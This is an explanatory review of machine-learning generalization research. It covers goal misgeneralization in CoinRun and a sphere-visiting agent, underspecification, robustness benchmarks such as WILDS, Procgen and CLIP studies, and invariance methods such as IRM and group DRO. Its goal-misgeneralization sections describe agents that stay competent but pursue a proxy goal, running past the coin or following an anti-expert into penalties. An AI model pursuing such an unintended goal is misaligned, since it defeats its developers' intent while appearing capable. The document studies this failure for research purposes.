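# Goal misgeneralization or distribution shift: what each description of a failure leads researchers to do

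## What do the two framings say about the same failure?

A machine-learning system can perform well in every situation its training covered and then fail in new ones. Researchers call the difference between the two sets of situations a distribution shift, and a situation unlike those in training out-of-distribution, or OOD. Weak performance out of distribution is one of the best-documented limits of learned systems. Two 2022 papers named and gave examples of one form of it, goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. A single failure can fit both descriptions, but each description points researchers towards different experiments and repairs.

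### The CoinRun experiment

The usual example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in Procgen, the set of 16 game-like environments that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. At each step, the CoinRun agent receives an image of 64 by 64 coloured pixels and picks one of 15 actions. It starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin. A generator builds the levels, so the platforms and obstacles vary, but the coin is always at the far right.

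In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. The trained agents crossed the levels competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged and jumped well, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

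Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same result. They also made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had presumably been hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly weaker effect, because their agents missed the coin less often than agents that could not see it would have. They also tested where the agents were heading by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

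### One failure, two descriptions

The distribution-shift framing treats the failure as error caused by a change in the data, and it does not require the agent to have a goal. In the training levels, being near the right-hand end always went with reward. This was a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in training but may not hold later. The network came to rely on that link, and moving the coin broke it.

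In the goal framing, training did not determine whether the agent would learn the intended goal of getting the coin or a proxy goal of reaching the right-hand end, because both called for nearly the same behaviour as long as the coin was at that end. When the coin is moved, the agent's skills carry over to the new levels, but it plays as if its goal were to reach the right-hand end.

| | Distribution-shift framing | Goal framing |
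|---|---|---|
| Measure | How far reward falls when the coin moves, or when backgrounds and obstacles change | Where the agent goes instead, and how reliably it gets there |
| Change in training | Broader data; methods that favour features whose relation to reward is the same across several training environments | Levels where the coin and the right-hand end call for different behaviour; inspection of the network for what it steers towards |
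| Do at deployment | Detect inputs unlike the training data and trust the output less | Keep several goals that fit the training record, and ask a supervisor when they recommend different actions |

The columns overlap. Shah and colleagues put more diverse training data first in their list of remedies, and anybody who works on robustness would do the same. The two framings differ on which kind of diversity to add. Procgen's generator already varied the levels a great deal, and Cobbe and colleagues had tested generalization in the usual way, by training on some levels and testing on others. They found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. But the unseen CoinRun levels also had the coin at the far right, so an agent that ignored coins could pass. The goal framing leads researchers to look at the coin's position, the one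 feature that nobody had varied, and Langosco and colleagues found that varying it in even a small share of levels helps a great deal.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a stronger reason to care about the distinction. It considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of how much reward each outcome brings. If the agent fails because the first model is poor, improving that model should help. If the reward model is biased, the same improvement lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. A standard fix for poor generalization can therefore do nothing or make the problem worse, as in CoinRun, where an agent that jumped better would reach the wrong end of the level more often.

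### Why training leaves the question open

Both framings rest on the same theory, which Shah and colleagues state for learned functions in general. Training selects one function from a large family according to its score on the training data. Suppose two of these functions, f₁ and f₂, both score well there but give different outputs on the data the system meets later. Which one training selects then depends not on the training score but on the inductive bias of the model and training method (their tendency to settle on one solution among those that fit) and on accidents such as the random starting values of the network's parameters. Misgeneralization occurs if training selects the function that does badly on the later data.

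In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied underspecification across a range of applications. Underspecification means that several learned functions fit the training data but behave differently in other settings. Held-out test data don't reveal it, because they come from the same source as the training data and all the functions do well on them.

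Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 grows at the same rate, 0.2 a day, as one with β = 0.3 and D = 10. Yet the standard equations predict that the first will peak with about 1.5 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 30 percent. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to the same early data from various starting values of D and got very different forecasts. One pair of equally good fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

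They found the pattern in real data too. They used data from a British biobank to build 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, all with similar accuracy on British participants. The predictors' accuracy varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British", and their accuracy rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a misleading feature improves the score on the training distribution. For example, some skin-lesion classifiers relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. A structural failure should appear in every retrained copy of a model. If the problem is underspecification, copies that differ only in their random seed should behave differently under a suitable stress test, which uses inputs designed to probe one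 particular property.

CoinRun fits this scheme awkwardly. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs right earn the same training reward, so the task is underspecified, and Langosco and colleagues describe it that way. But their agents failed in the same manner across random seeds, apparently because the inductive bias pushed every run toward the second policy. Retraining the agent many times and looking for disagreement would therefore have revealed little. Somebody had to think of moving the coin, and asking whether the agent might have learned a different goal is a good way to arrive at that test.

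### Defining goal misgeneralization by agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues tried to make the loose phrase "pursues a goal" computable. They started from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of describing any system that takes inputs and gives outputs. A device description states which output follows which input, while an agent description states what the system optimizes. The device description works better for a falling stone. For a strong Go program, the agent description is much shorter, since "it wants to win" replaces a huge list of numerical weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Bayes' rule then turns the comparison into a probability that the system is an agent, given only its behaviour and the observer's prior assumptions.

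Let τ stand for a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Langosco and colleagues define two mixtures:

- agent mixture: P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over possible goals R;
- device mixture: P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d), summed over possible input-output rules d.

By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the out-of-distribution test environment and the agent mixture gives its trajectories a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does.

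The definition was tested in a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. In the table, a lower figure in the middle columns means the mixture explains the path better.

| Behaviour | −log P, agent mixture | −log P, device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution: walks to the fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: walks to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
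| Capability failure: moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates purposeful movement from blundering, but it gives the robust policy and the misgeneralizing one the same score, 0.9999. The reward condition therefore has to distinguish them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition of goal misgeneralization formalizes goal-directedness but never specifies what counts as low reward. The evidence in the table is also modest. Langosco and colleagues scripted the four behaviours themselves, so the result shows only that the formula sorts clear cases correctly. They computed the mixtures only in this grid, and they concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to specify and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.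 For CoinRun, the claim that the agent pursues "move right" is based on observing its behaviour.

### Defining goal misgeneralization by capabilities

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. Under their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, is enough to make it do the task well there. The tuning must be small compared with learning the task from scratch. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to have a desire or an internal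 representation of a goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" is open to interpretation.

They ask three things of an example:

1. The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, without further training there.
2. It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
3. One can attribute a goal to it there, meaning that it scores near the optimum on some non-trivial task.

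The same failure can count as goal misgeneralization under one definition and not under the other. Suppose that a CoinRun agent runs past the coin because its network cannot recognize a coin away from the end wall, and that a small amount of tuning would not fix this. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent gets low reward while moving purposefully. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, the agent lacks a capability that the intended goal requires, so the case is capability misgeneralization, a failure in which the system stops behaving competently in the new situation.

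Their main example shows both kinds of failure in one agent, which another team had trained. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It receives positive reward for a correct visit and negative reward for an incorrect one, and it can observe these rewards. In training, it was often paired with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

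Shah and colleagues tested the agent under two distribution shifts. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as before but followed its new partner from one penalty to the next. It did far worse than a random policy, while an agent that did nothing would usually have received a reward of 0 or 1. Both shifts spoiled performance, but the anti-expert case is worse because the agent remained competent.

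Even in this example, a critic could say that the agent lacks a skill. To do well beside an anti-expert, it would have to react to the negative reward by leaving its partner and finding the order alone. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as traversing the environment and imitating another agent, so it may never have learned to explore in this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues more generally that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice, because in realistic settings a wrong goal may itself lead to capability failures.

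### What the disagreement is about

Langosco and colleagues (2022) call goal misgeneralization a type of out-of-distribution generalization failure, and Shah and colleagues (2022) call it a "strict subset of generalization failures", so neither paper offers it as an alternative to distribution shift. Nobody disputes that in CoinRun the data changed and the agent competently went to the wrong place. The framings differ in which tests and repairs they lead researchers to try next.

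*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) combines both framings in one definition, the proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended one by more than a set amount. The shift is an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. In the basic CoinRun experiment, α is zero and β is close to one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter condition, that the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in the training situations, and proves that training may then return a capable agent with the wrong goal. Definitions like these describe a shift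 in the data, but they have to compare two goals to identify which shift matters.

Researchers have to judge which framing is the better guide by the work each one leads to. A shared definition isn't enough, particularly since, with some ingenuity, one can redescribe almost any failure as pursuit of some goal. The same four questions apply to both kinds of work.

1. Does it expose failures that earlier tests missed? Moving the coin did, since the usual test on unseen levels could not have caught the problem.
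2. Does it lower the rate of failure compared with ordinary training? A good explanation of why the agent runs past the coin is not yet a method for getting it to stop.
3. Does it predict failures before anyone observes them? Shah and colleagues admit that the goal misgeneralization lens shows only that training could yield either goal, without predicting which. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, take up exactly this problem and try to forecast an agent's OOD behaviour from its training history.
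4. Does it reach systems in use? Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples give little information about how common it is. Four years later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose subject is general-purpose AI, still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the agent that ran past the coin.

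## What have robustness benchmarks and broader training data achieved?

Researchers who attribute a failure to changed data usually start by measuring how much worse the model performs on the new data. A robustness benchmark gives them a training set, one or more test sets that differ from it in a known way, and a score. The score can be the drop in performance from familiar to shifted data, or the result on the group of test cases where the model does worst.

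### WILDS: shifts from ordinary use

Many early benchmarks created a shift artificially, for example by recolouring handwritten digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead collects ten datasets whose shifts arise in practice. Each example has an input, a correct answer and a domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from. In some datasets, the test domains never appear in training. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from a new one. In others, the training and test data contain the same domains in different proportions, and a model is scored on the domain where it performs worst.

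The measured drop in performance depends on the comparison used. In the wheat dataset, models learn to find wheat heads in European fields and are then tested on North American ones. If the North American wheat grows more densely, any model will find it harder, and comparing scores there with scores on new European images would wrongly attribute that difficulty to the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on images from both regions and tested both models on the same North American fields. The second model scored 63.3 percent and the first 49.6, so models can learn the new fields, and the gap comes from the missing training data. Where there was too little data from the test region for this check, they used weaker comparisons.

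| Dataset and task | Shift | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumour in a tissue slide | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam: animal species in a photograph | New camera locations | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW: land use in a satellite image | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments: toxicity of an online comment | Worst demographic group | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 |
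| Py150: code completion | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, except that iWildCam uses an F1 score that gives rare species equal weight.

All ten WILDS datasets showed a drop in performance, but Koh and colleagues had selected them for that. They left out several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews because performance fell only modestly. They also rejected a dataset of New York police stops. Models did much worse on some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups didn't help, so the shift was not the cause. WILDS is good evidence that ordinary shifts can substantially reduce performance, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

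Koh and colleagues tested three training methods designed for distribution shift on the benchmark, and in general none of them beat ordinary training. The exception was CivilComments, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56 to 70 percent. They also cite earlier evidence that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. One method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

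After excluding the two datasets with small test groups, Koh and colleagues found that retrained copies of a model varied only slightly more on shifted data than on familiar data, with average standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 points. This result fits poorly with D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on several domains and choosing models on a separate shifted validation set may have reduced the spread.

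### Procgen: games with held-out levels

Procgen's generator can produce as many levels as a researcher wants, which removes the problem of scarce data. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of each game and testing on the full range of levels. To average over 16 games with different scoring, they convert the return R in each game to

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_max is roughly the best achievable return and R_min is the return of a policy trained with its view of the screen blanked out.

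Procgen exposed a weakness in the Atari games that researchers had long used as a standard test. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on Procgen levels in a fixed order, which roughly imitates those games. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the order became random, they proved to have learned almost nothing about the games in general. Larger networks generalized better. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a Procgen competition in 2020. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes it as the first competition, to its organizers' knowledge, to isolate generalization across a broad set of generated tasks.

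But Procgen's unseen levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so the test measures whether an agent has seen enough samples of one distribution, not how it copes with a different one. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the games to create a real shift. In hindsight, CoinRun's scoring constants contain a hint of what they found. An agent that can't see the screen scores 5 (R_min) out of a maximum of 10, and since the coin is the only reward, it must get the coin in about half of the levels. The coin is always on the right, so moving right and jumping is often enough to reach it.

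### Broader data as a remedy

If a system fails because its training left out some situations, the natural fix is to train it on more of them. In a simulator, engineers can do this with domain randomization. They randomly vary properties such as textures, lighting and camera position, in the hope that the network will handle the real world as one more variation. Tobin and colleagues used the technique in 2017 to move networks from simulation to the real world. Robots still have trouble with visual shifts, and *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which cites that work, examines such failures in a robot-control model. Procgen's generator randomizes games in much the same way. In both cases a person decides which properties vary, and the network can still rely on any property that doesn't.

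The other approach is to collect so much varied data that nobody has to choose. A developer pretrains a general model on this data and then uses the model for many tasks. The best-studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Earlier image classifiers were mostly trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most of those classifiers were about 12 percentage points less accurate than on the original, while CLIP was about 6 points less accurate.

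CLIP differed from its predecessors in several ways at once, so the gain could have come from its language training, its loss function, its size or its images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated these causes. They needed a measure that did not simply reward better models, because a classifier with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually has higher accuracy on shifted tests too. They fitted a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy for ImageNet-trained models. The effective robustness of a new model f is its distance above that curve:

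ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f).

Fang and colleagues then recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images with this text, using CLIP's approach, and another on the same images with class labels. On most of the shifted tests, both sets of models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so training with language had not itself added robustness.

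Fang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does give extra robustness. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then taught it class labels using only the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one class name. It reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for CLIP training. Different prompts and loss functions also made little difference, and earlier work had shown that shrinking a training set at random lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of the robustness gain.

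### Generalization or coverage?

That conclusion doesn't explain what the varied images do. They might teach a network features that work in unfamiliar settings, or they might just include the settings that were supposed to be unfamiliar in the test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They built a classifier to tell natural photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and used it to extract 57 million natural images. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on these and tested them on cleaned sets of renditions.

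The model that had seen only natural images got 17.8 percent of the renditions right. A model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, which included renditions, got 39.6 percent. A third model, trained on the natural images with 13 million of them replaced by renditions, got 40.8 percent. All three models scored between 37 and 40 percent on natural images, so the natural-only model was not worse in general. An earlier study had removed near-duplicates of the test images from LAION and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at least 11 million renditions left in that study's training data. They call the apparent out-of-distribution skill of web-trained models an "illusion".

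*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this word is a little too strong. They trained CLIP models on mixtures of image styles, using training sets of comparable size, and tested every model on the same sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images almost only | 19.5% |
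| Natural images and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes on the test's answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art and other styles helped the model with sketches it had never seen, closing slightly less than half the gap between the lowest and highest scores. Varied training data therefore does produce some real generalization. But models still failed on very simple "quickdraw" doodles, however varied the rest of their training was. Ordinary classifiers also gained from variety in these experiments, though CLIP still outperformed them, so the training method may matter somewhat more than Fang and colleagues found.

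The third row matters most for comparing the framings. Adding sketches of some classes made the model slightly worse at recognizing sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the classes sketched in its training data. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers, accuracy rose by almost nine points. The broader data had introduced a new spurious correlation, and the amount of variety mattered less than which features varied together.

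### Where the benchmarks stand in 2025 and 2026

Web-scale training has also made some robustness tests less informative. For years the standard test of image robustness was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that web collections already contain plenty of blurred and noisy images. Scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off, and a high score no longer shows whether a model generalizes or was trained on images with similar damage.

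Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and, in a laboratory, 19 people. The new distortions distinguished between the models far better than the old tests did, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers, although people had once been well ahead. Models have made large progress on this kind of shift, but it is a narrow kind because the correct label stays the same and only the surface of the image changes.

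WILDS remains in use, mostly as a source of individual datasets. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) uses iWildCam and FMoW to test ways of fine-tuning CLIP. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, and counts CivilComments among the cases where the method holds up under shift. Koh and colleagues had originally used CivilComments for nearly the opposite purpose, and found a gap of 36 points. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different models and different scores, but they show that calling something robust means little without naming the score.

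Distribution shift is still a problem for general-purpose models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, devotes a chapter to it and warns that these models occasionally make unacceptable errors.

### What an aggregate score leaves out

Suppose a researcher moves the coin in CoinRun, and two agents each collect it in 40 percent of levels. In the other levels, one agent falls into chasms, while the other crosses them safely but runs past the coin. Both have an average return of 4 out of 10, so a researcher who sees only the average can't tell that better jumping would help the first agent but not the second.

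The usual terms for distribution shifts don't help here because they classify changes in the data, not what the system did in response. The 2026 survey distinguishes changes in the inputs, in how often each answer is correct, and in the relation between input and answer. Langosco and colleagues also recorded the system's behavior, counting separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. That was easy in a platform game, where competent play is easy to recognize. They note that the same separation is difficult for classifiers, which only output a label.

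Some benchmarks report more than an average score. For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues compute error rates for toxic and harmless comments separately within each demographic group. If a classifier treats the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, it will flag many harmless comments about that group, and the separate error rates will show this. Koh and colleagues chose the groups because earlier researchers had found classifiers making this association. Li and colleagues measure whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same images. This overlap can differ widely between models of equal accuracy. Both measures help narrow down what a system relies on, but neither can identify it conclusively.

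Averages were only part of the problem with CoinRun. Because the coin never moved, no breakdown of the original scores could have exposed an agent that ignored it. Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that once the generator also varies the coin's position, the benchmark will catch this failure. Once somebody has identified the missing variation, broadening the training data can also be an easy repair. The agents of Langosco and colleagues improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of training levels.

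The reply gives no method for finding the next missing variation. A generator's designers hold countless properties fixed without thinking about them, and nobody can vary them all. Benchmark builders narrow the search by guessing what a model depends on. Li and colleagues suspected that vision models rely on texture and small local details, so they chose some of their distortions to destroy those cues. Researchers make the same kind of guess about behaviour when they ask whether an agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand wall.

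## When do invariance methods work?

Invariance methods are meant to reduce this guessing. A developer may not know which features a model will misuse, but often knows which hospital, camera or country each training example came from. A feature that predicts the answer equally well across these sources is more likely to keep working elsewhere than one whose predictive value varies. Invariance methods build this comparison into training. In this literature, an "environment" is data collected under one set of conditions.

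*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) explains the idea with pictures of cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80 percent of the cows from one country stand on grass and 90 percent of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs in strength, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which discards this evidence that shape is the more stable feature.

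The same reasoning links invariance to causation. Suppose that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y:

- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²;
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives X₁ a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Predicting Y from both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and X₁ a small one in each. Ordinary training selects the rule that uses both variables because X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does in both environments. But if something later changes how X₂ arises, that rule can be wrong by any amount, while the rule that uses only the cause, X₁, still holds.

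### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. R_e is the average loss in environment e. The method chooses Φ and w to

minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments, provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately.

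The proviso is meant to exclude features like grass. A classifier that uses only the background should assign "cow" a higher probability given grass in one country than in the other, so no single w is best in both. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape doesn't have this problem.

Checking the proviso exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for every environment at each step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty. They let Φ produce the prediction itself, fix w at the number 1, and

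minimize Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, measured at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ is zero, the method becomes ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM).

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can predict at most 75 percent of the labels. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test environment.

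| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without using colour | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and did far worse than guessing once the correlation between colour and label reversed. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower in training but about 50 points higher in the test. That test accuracy was within about 6 points of a network whose input contained no colour, even though IRM was given no information identifying colour as the problem.

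However, the result depends on the details. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested a variant with two colours per label and tried two ways of dividing the images into environments, one of them with colour ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. With the original IRM code, neither division gave better results than ordinary training, although a network trained on grey images solved the task perfectly.

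### Two related objectives

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss in whichever environment is currently worst:

minimize the largest R_e(f) among the training environments.

Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation, or REx, in 2020. It adds a penalty when a predictor does better in some environments than in others:

minimize Σ R_e(f) + β × (variance of the R_e(f)).

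A simplified version of Colored MNIST shows how these objectives differ. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two numbers, X₁ for the digit and X₂ for the colour. X₁, X₂ and the label Y are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The multiple of X₁ that best predicts Y is 0.5·X₁, and the multiple of X₂ that best predicts Y on the pooled training data is 0.7·X₂. The scores of these two predictors follow from the percentages above.

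| Quantity | Colour, 0.7·X₂ | Digit, 0.5·X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss where colour is 90% reliable | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| Loss where colour is 80% reliable | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Sum (ordinary training) | 0.510 | 0.750 |
| Largest loss (group DRO) | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Sum of squared slopes (IRM penalty) | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Variance of the losses (REx penalty) | 0.0049 | 0 |
| Loss where colour is 10% reliable (test) | 1.305 | 0.375 |

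Ordinary training and group DRO both favour colour over the digit, because colour predicts the label better even in the training environment where it is less reliable. IRM and REx favour the digit if their penalties are weighted heavily enough. For IRM, the penalty weight λ must exceed about 24.5.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild technical conditions, minimizing the largest loss across training environments, as group DRO does, amounts to minimizing some weighted average of their losses. Reweighting environments that all favour colour can't make a model rely on the digit instead. Group DRO is more useful when a small group of examples breaks the spurious correlation and ordinary training neglects that group. It was the method that helped the worst-performing group in the CivilComments dataset from WILDS.

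### How many environments are enough?

Colored MNIST is an easy case because it has two training environments and only one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses the case of many spurious features. In its model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data from each of E environments, so none of the failures comes from having too few examples.

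If the input is a linear mixture of the features and the predictor is also linear, whether IRM works depends on the number of training environments, E, and the number of environmental features, d. When E is greater than d, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features. When E is d or less, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Roughly, each environment exposes some unstable combinations of features, and with too few environments some unstable combination always looks stable. A dataset of photographs from five hospitals may have far more environmental features than environments.

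Their result for non-linear predictors is worse. They show that some predictor nearly minimizes the penalized IRM objective and looks almost identical to the ideal one in training, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input in environments far enough from the training ones. If the environmental correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of losses. The non-linear theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and a network's inductive bias might steer training away from it. But if the method needs a favourable inductive bias to work, it hasn't solved the problem it was designed for.

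Kamath and colleagues also found that the penalty researchers use in practice can behave differently from IRM as defined. In their experiment, the digit was 90 percent reliable in every environment, while colour was 80 percent reliable in one training environment and 75 percent in the other. They then reversed the colour correlation for the test. The full version of IRM ignored colour and had a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training. The predictor that a very strong penalty selects relied on colour more than the ordinarily trained one did, and had a loss of 0.38.

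This happens because a zero slope is a weaker condition than true invariance. A predictor can mix the digit and the colour in proportions that make the slope zero in every environment, even though the relation between its output and the label varies. Kamath and colleagues show that adding environments doesn't fix this if colour is more than 72 percent reliable in each new one, because the penalty still selects the same predictor. When they trained neural networks on the corresponding coloured digits, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training, but no worse.

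They also prove that having many training environments doesn't guarantee that relations stable across them will hold in unseen ones. In one example, the environments vary continuously along a scale from 0 to 1, and the training data cover every environment between 0 and 0.25. Relations that are stable across that range can still fail beyond it. A guarantee requires stronger assumptions about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones, and the training data can't confirm those assumptions.

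### DomainBed

Theory can show that a method may fail, but developers also want to know whether it usually beats the alternative. By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for generalizing to new environments, but many of the papers used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

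DomainBed's first release contained nine training methods and seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, photographs from wildlife cameras, and collections that mix photographs with drawings. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the others. They tried each method with 20 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as λ. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

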